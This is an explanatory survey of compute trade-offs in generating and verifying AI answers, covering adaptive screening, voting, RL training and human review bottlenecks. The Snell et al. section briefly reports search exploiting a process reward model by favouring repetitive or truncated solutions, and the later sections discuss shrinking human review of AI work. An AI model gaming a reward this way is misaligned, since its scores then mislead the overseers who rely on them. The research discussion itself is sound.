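### A cheap screen before an expensive check

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out the best way to do this. In its model, a low-cost screen scores every candidate, and the search ends only when an expensive verifier passes one. The verifier's verdict counts as the truth. Here c_g includes the cost of the screen, c_v is the cost of the verifier, and h is the chance that a candidate with a given score passes.

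Suppose first that the system knows how scores relate to h, and let J be the lowest possible expected cost of the whole search. After seeing a candidate's score, the system can discard the candidate and start again, at an expected cost of J. It can also check the candidate and start again only if it fails, at an expected cost of c_v + (1 − h)J. Checking has the lower expected cost when hJ is greater than c_v, or equivalently when h is above the threshold θ = c_v/J.

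The threshold has to satisfy one more condition. Drawing a candidate costs c_g, and under the best policy it must save exactly that much on average. This gives

c_v · E[max(h − θ, 0)] = θ · c_g,

where E means the average over candidates. The optimal cost of the search is c_v/θ. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that a system that knows these quantities gains nothing by storing rejected candidates for later. If a candidate isn't worth checking now, drawing a new one will always be the better option.

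Suppose one candidate in ten scores high and passes half the time, while the rest pass 2% of the time. Generating and scoring a candidate costs 1, and checking it costs 10. Since 6.8% of all candidates would pass, checking every one costs an average of 11/0.068, or about 162, per accepted answer. Checking only the high scorers takes an average of 20 candidates and two checks per accepted answer, which costs 40. The threshold θ is then 10/40 = 0.25, which is between the two groups' chances of passing and so is consistent with checking only the high scorers.

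If a check costs only 0.1, the result reverses. Checking every candidate costs 16, while checking only the high scorers costs 20, because screening discards low-scoring candidates that would have passed. Screening is worthwhile only when a check costs more than about 0.42 times the cost of a candidate.

Astra's written check is above that level, and Luna's is far below it. If Luna's scores sorted Astra's candidates as well as they do in this example, checking every candidate with Astra would cost $2.71 per passing answer, and using Luna as a screen would lower that to $1.91.

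A good screen can also make some expensive checks unnecessary by accepting answers directly. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that, with a calibrated screen, the best policy is to accept candidates with high scores, reject those with low scores and send only the rest to the expensive verifier. If a candidate has a 99% chance of being right and a wrong answer would cost $5 in all, accepting it unchecked loses 5 cents on average, half the price of Astra's check. Calibration alone isn't enough, however, because a screen that gave every candidate the average solve rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

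### Searching without knowing the threshold

Nobody knows in advance how scores relate to correctness on a new problem. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADAP, that learns this as it runs. In each round, it draws new candidates, adds them to a pool of unchecked ones, ranks the pool by score and checks the highest-ranked. The budget grows from round to round, so easy problems finish early, when the budget is still small.

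The only assumption behind ADAP is that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Under this assumption, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of a policy with full information about the scores. This factor is too large to be useful for estimating a budget, but it is the same for every problem, however hard. Without some assumption of this kind, the scores couldn't guide which candidates to check, and in the worst case the ratio of ADAP's cost to the informed policy's would grow in proportion to c_v/c_g.

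The researchers tested ADAP on problems from a mathematics competition and from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with each check set to use ten times as much of the budget as a candidate. They compared it with fixed policies, which always draw the same number of candidates and check the same number of top scorers. The smallest-budget fixed policy that solved every problem used 2.5 times as much budget as ADAP in mathematics and 5.1 times as much in programming. These ratios rose to 2.9 and 5.5 if the policy had to work for all ten random orderings of the samples. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

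A fixed policy draws and checks many candidates on every problem because its settings have to suit the hardest one. In mathematics it drew 439 candidates per problem and checked 416 of them, so the screen avoided very few checks. ADAP drew 274 and checked 155. The screen was much weaker in mathematics, where it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 87% in programming.

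Dughmi and colleagues left out problems that the generator never solved in 512 attempts, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. A real user can't identify such problems in advance, and ADAP has no rule for giving up, so it would run indefinitely on a problem the model can't solve. They also assumed the cost of a check. Their checks compared final answers or ran tests, and comparing answers takes almost no computing. ADAP still beat the fixed policy, by factors of 2.4 and 3.3, when a check cost the same as a candidate. It did less well against policies that knew roughly how hard each problem was. A policy that sorted problems by true difficulty into ten groups, each with its own fixed numbers, had about half of ADAP's total cost in mathematics and 63% of it in programming.

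### Checks compared with more votes

For problems with a short final answer, a user can skip the verifier, use the whole budget to generate candidates, and take a majority vote. Earlier studies often compared verifiers with voting at the same number of candidates, which leaves out the compute used for checking.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, corrected for this. If a system writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

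S(1 + λV).

Their trained verifier wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2), so a solution checked 32 times takes about as much compute as 65 unchecked ones.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved MATH problems and a fine-tuned copy checked its solutions. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But once checking was included, it needed up to 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and spending compute on checks made sense only beyond that point.

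The pattern was similar for QwQ-32B, an early open reasoning model, on the 2025 AIME competition. Verification needed 4 times the computing to match voting and 16 times to improve on it by 2.5%. Verification helped more on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting, and on AIME 2024 it nearly doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's score, though it took 256 times the computing.

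Singhi and colleagues also estimated how the best split between solutions and checks changes as the budget C grows. The best number of solutions rose as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each. These exponents come from one family of verifiers on mathematics problems, and they don't give the starting numbers. A fine-tuned verifier also reached a given accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the computing needed when prompting an ordinary model.

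### Cheaper ways to check reasoning models

A verifier that only gives a score avoids most of this computation. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The scorer read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 2% as much computing as writing them. When Heimdall, a specialised verifier, wrote one check of each solution, the checks took over 50% more computing than writing the solutions.

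Choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting, as with other reward models. But the scores were useful as weights in a vote, where the system adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On AIME 2025 with 32 solutions, one attempt was right 51.9% of the time, the highest-scoring solution 60.8%, a plain vote 66.6% and a weighted vote 68.8%. A variant that penalises answers that few solutions gave was right 69.1% of the time.

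Combining scores with votes also beat written checks at moderate budgets, by up to 15.3% when both had the same amount of time. Written checks did better only when the budget exceeded the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions, at which point more candidates added little. Montgomery and colleagues therefore agree with Singhi and colleagues that a small budget should go mostly to candidates, but also show that scoring them is worth 2% more compute.

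More elaborate checking has yet to show a clear advantage over voting with the same amount of compute. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has language models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or gives none. With open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one run generated as many tokens as about 8.5 ordinary attempts. The system certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were correct. A vote among eight attempts, set to answer the same share of questions, was right 82.9% of the time. Because the test used only 100 questions, the difference could be anything from 8 points in favour of voting to 18 points in favour of verification.

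Some of that money went to answers that were never checked. In one diagnostic run, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, but 52 of those ended before any judge saw an answer because the system couldn't put it into the required format. The system is probably most useful where a wrong answer has serious consequences and declining to answer is acceptable. On the much easier MATH-500 problems, certification raised precision by at most 5 points and left 13 to 27% of attempts unanswered.

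How the checker uses its tokens also matters. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a system that proposes specific errors and then votes on whether each is real caught at least as many wrong solutions as repeated overall verdicts did, at every budget shown and under the same limit on false rejections.

Crediting a gain to either the candidates or the check alone can be misleading. *VERDICT* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images and text, reports a cost of 3.8 times that of a single answer, with 3.0 for three candidates and 0.8 for checking. Choosing at random among the three added 0.56 points of accuracy, although on average a random choice should do no better than a single answer. Choosing with the check added another 3.28 points. The check needs the extra candidates to choose from, so the whole gain of 3.84 points should be compared with the whole added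 cost, which is 2.8 times that of a single answer.

Sometimes a separate check isn't worth any of the budget. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that when voting on questions about videos already did about as well as the available candidates allowed, verification didn't help and sometimes hurt. In other cases the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself, which also took less compute because it didn't have to read the candidates. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared checking selected answers with giving the model more room for its first attempt. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, both were about equally accurate, but the longer first attempt used fewer tokens. Checking only selected answers did take less compute than checking every answer, and it changed fewer right answers into wrong ones.

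### A small trial instead of a fixed rule

These results suggest several rules of thumb, such as using the budget for candidate solutions first, or increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks. Iyengar tested rules like these in October 2026 against a planner called SPLIT. SPLIT usually draws 32 samples for each problem in a small set with known answers, and measures how often the generator is right and how often the verifier is wrong. It then uses the success formula to predict how well each division of the budget would work, and picks the best.

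On problems the planner had not seen, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, for decisions about how often to consult a language-model judge.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
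| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Plan based on a trial | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The exponents did quite well here. The rule based on them lost far more, about 12 points, in an experiment where it also had to choose a generator for MATH problems. Iyengar had the rule always use the most accurate model, and small budgets didn't cover even one sample from that model. The planner instead drew three samples from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. Singhi and colleagues never proposed their exponents as a way to choose a model, so this failure is little evidence against their advice on splitting a budget between solutions and checks.

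The best rule also depends on how providers charge. On competition programming problems, always choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost was optimal when all models had the same price per token, but lost 3.3 to 4.7 points under the other pricing schemes. The planner stayed within 0.62 points of the optimum under every scheme. Iyengar modelled prices with a simple formula based on model size, not with any provider's price list.

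These comparisons leave out the cost of the trial itself. Somebody has to supply the correct answers, and the results hold only for similar problems and the same models. A few hundred labelled examples are a small expense for a company that processes thousands of similar requests, but someone with a single hard problem can't run such a trial and would have to rely on rules of thumb or on a method like ADAP that learns during the search.

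### Moving money between problems

Stopping as soon as a candidate passes is an easy way to save. In Iyengar's simulations on competition programming, it cut spending by 5 to 25% with nearly the same success rate as using the full budget on each problem. Giving the savings to unsolved problems raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, because most of those problems were too hard for any of the generators.

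A user who knows something about each problem's difficulty can divide the budget better. The chance that attempt n + 1 is the first to succeed is p(1 − p)^n, which is highest when p = 1/(n + 1). After nine attempts, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem with a solve rate of 0.1. It adds only 0.1 points at a solve rate of 0.5, because an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded, and 0.9 points at 0.01. A planned budget should therefore favour problems of intermediate difficulty, and shift toward harder ones as it grows.

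*Give Up to Get More* (2026) examines how good this knowledge has to be. With no information about individual problems, the best policy is to take the unsolved ones in turn, which agrees with the Reset-and-Discard result of Meir and colleagues. Standard methods for learning which problem to try next, such as Thompson sampling, end up taking turns too. They do better only if they start with estimates of each problem's solve rate. Thompson sampling lost this advantage when added noise reduced the estimates' rank correlation with the true rates to between 0.3 and 0.4.

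Training runs and benchmarks can meet this condition, because they reuse the same problems and can store past results. But the stored rates need adjusting whenever the model or verifier changes, and the study didn't measure how much work that takes.

The calculation changes again if every accepted answer has to be new, as in a search for molecules or theorems. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) assume that a few valid answers are common and the rest increasingly rare, with the kth most common appearing with probability proportional to k^−α, for some α above one. Finding D distinct valid answers then takes on the order of D^α draws. If α is 1.5, finding twice as many takes about 2.8 times as many draws.

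False acceptances also matter more as the search goes on. Suppose half of the candidates are wrong, and the verifier has the usual t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. At first, one candidate in ten is right and new, so the verifier accepts 90 new discoveries and 25 wrong answers out of every 1,000 candidates. Later, when only one in a thousand is right and new, it accepts about one discovery and still 25 wrong answers. To keep the collection equally reliable, the false acceptance rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%.

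## Repeated sampling compared with a larger or further trained model

A user who pays for ten candidates and ten checks on one question pays the same again on the next. Training a better model costs far more up front but raises the solve rate for every later question of the same kind.

### The break-even number of queries

Training pays for itself once the number of queries exceeds its extra cost divided by the saving per query. In the running example, with a solve rate of 0.1 and an error-free 10-cent check, a correct answer costs $1.84. Suppose $100,000 of further training raises the solve rate to 0.5 without changing the price of a candidate. A correct answer then costs 37 cents, so each query saves $1.47 and the training breaks even after about 68,000 queries.

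A larger model usually also costs more per candidate. If it reaches the same solve rate of 0.5 at five times the price, a correct answer costs $1.04 and the break-even point rises to 125,000 queries. At ten times the price, a correct answer costs $1.88, so the larger model never breaks even. Small models can also be better value in practice. In the 2024 price comparison by Brown and colleagues, five attempts with a cheap model cost less than one attempt with a leading one.

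Verifier errors strengthen the case for training over repeated sampling. With the running example's flawed verifier, increasing the solve rate from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the precision ceiling from 67% to 95%. The real gain may be smaller, because a better generator's wrong answers are often harder for the verifier to catch.

### A small model with more attempts against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two ways of using computation on the MATH benchmark in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They worked with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and first looked for the best way to use extra computation on each question.

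One method was search guided by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Beam search samples many first steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones, samples several continuations of each, and repeats. Beam search beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but often did worse when it was large. A version that wrote a few steps ahead before scoring each step generally did worst for the computation it used. The researchers attribute this to search exploiting the reward model. Some of the solutions it favoured ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

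The other method was revision, in which the model reads its earlier attempts before writing a new one. Prompting alone did not make the model good at this, so the researchers trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a related correct one. The trained model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the researchers used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the answers in a sequence instead of taking the last one. With this selection, revising in sequence did slightly better than drawing the same number of independent answers.

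The best method depended on how hard a question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted questions into five levels by solve rate:

- On the two easiest levels, more beam search lowered accuracy, while revision worked best with the whole budget in one sequence.
- On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Revision on the harder questions worked best with a mixture of separate attempts and revisions.
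- On the hardest level, no search method made much progress.

Choosing the method by question difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-N with up to four times less computation. With search, 16 samples did almost as well as best-of-N with 64, and with revision, 64 samples did better than best-of-N with 256. But the researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count the computation this took. The fourfold saving therefore shows what the method could achieve if predicting difficulty took little computation. A user who had to generate those 2,048 samples would use more computation than the method saved.

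They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer. A model with M times the parameters takes M times the computation both to train and to run. If the small model may use the same total, its computation per question can rise by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, at one answer per question, divided by the number it read in training. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as much computation per token as generation. For M = 14, the three values of R in the study give these factors:

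| R | Computation per question for the small model, relative to one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When the models were expected to get little use, the small model could make hundreds of attempts within the budget, and it generally outperformed the larger model on easy and medium questions and sometimes on harder ones. With heavy use, the budget allowed only about 16 attempts. The small model still did better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on the harder ones. On the hardest level, extra attempts helped so little that training was the better use of the budget.

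The formula also gives a break-even point. If the small model needs 64 attempts to match the larger one, the larger model uses less total compute once R exceeds 0.78. If the small model needs 14 attempts or fewer, the larger one never uses less. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the larger one could have used extra attempts too.

### Turning verified samples into training data

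A developer can combine sampling and training by using verified samples as training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer draws candidates for many problems, discards those the verifier rejects, and trains the model to produce the rest. This training data includes any wrong candidates the verifier accepts. With the running example's verifier, they would make up a third of the data on problems with a solve rate of 0.1.

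Distillation of best-of-N works similarly. The developer runs best-of-N on a large set of questions and trains the model to give the selected answers on its first attempt. If this worked perfectly, one sample from the trained model would be as good as the best of N from the original. In practice, the trained model keeps only part of the benefit. When a model checks its own samples, the gain from filtering also shrinks after a few rounds.

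Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after pretraining, also learns from the failures. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of one or zero. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage,

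(r − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure has an advantage of −0.4. A rare success therefore has a strong effect.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a solve rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

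All three methods spread the cost of verification over later use. A million checks at 10 cents each cost $100,000, but if the trained model answers 100 million questions, that is a tenth of a cent per question. Training can't fully replace a check at the time of use, because it makes wrong answers less common but doesn't show a user which answers are still wrong.

### Learning from scores and learning by imitation

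Developers can also train a model without a verifier, by having it imitate correct solutions from people or a stronger model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, imitation makes poorer use of longer answers than methods that learn from scores. They count rejection-sampling fine-tuning as imitation, since the model trains only on the correct solutions, without scores. They count reinforcement learning and best-of-N with a trained verifier as verification.

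In their analysis, a model may write up to H tokens. It scores nothing until it reaches the correct solution, then one point for every remaining token, so faster solutions score higher. With n training examples, any imitation method falls short of the best achievable score by an amount proportional to H/√n in the worst case. A simple verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H, while the upper limit on the second stays constant.

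The result requires the starting model's solutions to the same problem to vary widely in how quickly they succeed. This variation hurts imitation, because the imitating model has to copy many different styles without learning which are efficient. The starting model must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions that score slightly above its own average, since otherwise a verifier has nothing better to find.

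In tests on Llama models, about a quarter of correct solutions to MATH problems scored far enough above average to meet the theory's threshold. The chance of drawing such a solution is therefore roughly a quarter of the solve rate, or one in 400 at a solve rate of 1%. The guarantee weakens in proportion as this chance falls, so the theory supports verification most strongly on problems that the model already solves fairly often.

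The researchers compared best-of-N using a trained verifier with a model trained to imitate sequences of failed attempts ending in a correct one. Best-of-N reached the same accuracy with an eighth of the computation per question, or a sixth of the training data. On problems where solutions varied little, however, the imitation-trained model was about two percentage points more accurate. The larger experiments did not include full reinforcement learning because it required too much computation for long answers.

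The proof also assumes that the solutions the model imitates come from something close to the starting model. It leaves open whether a much stronger teacher could supply methods that the model would almost never find on its own.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training only makes solutions a model can already produce more common, a model that fails on a problem in thousands of attempts will probably still fail after training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models' coverage before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved at successive stages of one training run.

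| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Further training sharply raised the success rate on one attempt but slightly lowered coverage with 256 attempts, even on the training problems. The researchers found the same crossover in other mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks. On one set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved.

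An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the solve rate on one problem from 0.1 to 0.9 but lowers it on the other from 0.01 to 0.001. Average success on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, average coverage falls from 96% to 61%, because all the attempts on the second problem now usually fail.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that coverage gives credit for answers that are correct by luck. They instead counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and a language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than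 unsound reasoning does, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound reasoning.

Luck probably explains only part of the original finding. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

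Longer training on more varied tasks hasn't removed the effect either. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. One model with unusually long reinforcement learning solved 48 questions that its predecessor never solved, but failed on 175 that its predecessor had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the trained model still did better at the largest number of attempts. The net losses were much smaller for models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

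A controlled experiment explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised the success rate with one attempt but not with 128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised coverage with 128 attempts on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was correct, so lucky answers can't explain the gain.

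Models seem to need outside help to solve problems beyond their reach. Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its coverage at every number of attempts. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained a model on a teacher's solutions to only 20 problems and then applied reinforcement learning. The model had first solved ten of these problems after slightly more than 32 attempts, and the other ten were just beyond its reach in 256. Average coverage with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

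Reinforcement learning can add abilities, but mostly when the training problems are hard enough to be new but easy enough that some attempts succeed. On familiar mathematics, it mainly makes rare correct answers common. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 grade-school problems right only after training, but the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The same study found a modest but real improvement in reasoning after longer training.

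### What training leaves for sampling to do

If further training mainly makes rare correct answers more common, it does in advance what repeated sampling would otherwise do at each query. Users who make only one attempt gain the most from this training, while those with a reliable verifier and a large sampling budget gain less and may solve more of the hardest problems by sampling the earlier model, or both versions.

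Even then, repeated sampling remains worthwhile. In the run that Yue and colleagues measured, going from one attempt to 256 raised the share of new problems solved by 59 percentage points before training and by 36 afterwards. On the training problems, the gain fell further, from 57 points to 22. Most users will gain less, because these figures are for a perfect verifier.

If training adds abilities, repeated sampling and further training support each other. Sampling many attempts finds the first correct solutions to a hard problem, training makes them common, and the improved model can then solve problems it could not solve before. In that case, extra sampling is most valuable to the developer during training, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every attempt at a problem fails.

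### Parallel attempts in current systems

Reasoning models now do some of this searching inside a single answer by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Snell and colleagues' model could do this only after special training. This built-in checking may be why separate self-checks add so little for reasoning models.

Developers still use many parallel attempts on the hardest problems, as in DeepSeek's proof-writing system and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. These results show what a large search can achieve, but without a comparison at equal cost, they don't show how much of the success came from the number of attempts.

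Benchmarks with repeated runs give a better measure of the remaining gain. On CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra always solved 138 tasks and sometimes solved another 44, which puts its average success on one attempt between 60% and 68%. It solved 73% of tasks at least once in four attempts, a gain of 4 to 13 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives a gain of 7 to 20 points. The gain was larger on the small set of games in CUA-SWE, where a second attempt alone added 21 points for GPT-6 Astra.

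GPT-6 Astra averages about two attempts per CWE-bench task if an operator stops at the first success or after four attempts. More than half of those attempts go to the 68 tasks it never solved, so an operator who knew when to give up could avoid many of them.

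## When a person has to do the checking

An operator can buy as many model checks as the budget allows, but expert reviewers have limited hours. When reviewing a candidate costs far more than generating one, those hours determine how many results get reviewed, and extra samples only lengthen the queue.

Suppose each review takes 109 minutes, the average OpenAI measured for a set of professional tasks. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week gets through 22 candidates. If a model produces 100 a week, the queue grows by 78 every week, and after a year it holds three and a half years of work.

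If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the number of correct results approved each week is

(hours available ÷ hours per review) × (share of reviewed candidates that are correct).

This formula does not include the price of a candidate. At a solve rate of 0.1, the reviewer approves about two correct results a week. More samples can still help if an automatic screen selects which ones the reviewer sees. With the running example's error rates (t = 0.9 and f = 0.05), two thirds of the candidates that pass the screen would be correct, and the reviewer would approve about 15 a week. About 160 candidates a week are enough to keep the reviewer busy, and more would help only if the screen became stricter.

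### Two hours of review for seven hours of work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured these costs for ordinary professional work. They collected tasks from experienced people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. On 220 of the tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do one, worth $361 at median wages. An expert grader took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's attempt.

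The researchers then estimated what would happen if the professional tried a model first, reviewed the result, and did the whole task by hand if the result fell short. If the model takes M minutes, the review R and the task H, and the model's work is good enough with probability w, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For w, they used the share of attempts that graders preferred to a professional's work. In the last two columns of the table, a figure above 1 means a saving compared with a professional who uses no model.

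| Model | Win rate, w | Speed of the model alone | Speed with review and rework | Cost saving with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, but the whole procedure was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the procedure took longer than doing the task without a model. Trying the model saves time only if the win rate w is above (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should have higher win rates. But if a review still took 109 minutes, even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times as fast.

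Asking GPT-5 again until it succeeds raises the estimated speed to 1.39 times, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this assumption is too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the prompt and get quicker at reviewing. But tasks that a model has already failed tend to be harder than average, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

The standard for success was also strict, since work can be usable without being better than a professional's. Other experts rated about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing attempts as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only work of that kind, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, making the process 2.2 times as fast as working alone.

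The review times are a rough guide too, because the graders ranked pieces of work side by side, while someone reviewing a model's draft usually has nothing to compare it with. Human review is also imperfect, since two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

### Thirteen answers from 700 open problems

Qualified reviewers are harder to find for research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked "open" in an online database of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that they had too few experts to read an answer to every problem, so they ran Aletheia's own verifier on the answers first.

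The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them from other specialities, quickly narrowed these down to 27, and specialists examined those carefully. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had identified published solutions to five of these and rediscovered solutions to the other three. The remaining five answers seemed to be new, with two solving whole problems and three solving parts. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

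The verifier cut the number of answers people had to read by 70%, but they still read about 16 for each meaningful solution and 42 for each new one. Non-specialists read the answers quickly first, so specialists, whose time was scarcest, saw only about two candidates per meaningful solution. The team graded only answers that passed the verifier, so these figures leave out any correct answers it rejected.

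Feng and colleagues spent longest finding out whether someone had already published a solution and whether the problem as written was the one Erdős intended. During this work, the count of new solutions fell from nine to five. Checking the proofs took less time, so a forecast of review time based only on the time needed to read a proof would have been much too low.

### Twice the code and less human review

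In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

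The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automatic review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply large changes in absolute numbers. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose by a factor of about nine. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment.

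The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reverts miss undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A flat revert rate could also mean that the earlier human reviews had caught few serious faults, in which case the company lost little by dropping the reviews.

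### The prediction that unchecked work will spread

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around this bottleneck. They argue that computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which do not get cheaper in the same way. The range of work that machines can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check. They call this difference the "Measurability Gap", and they call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone".

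They expect firms to deploy such work anyway. A firm that skips the review keeps the whole saving, while customers and the public bear part of the loss if something goes wrong. They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge this kind of work, and experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. They think using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

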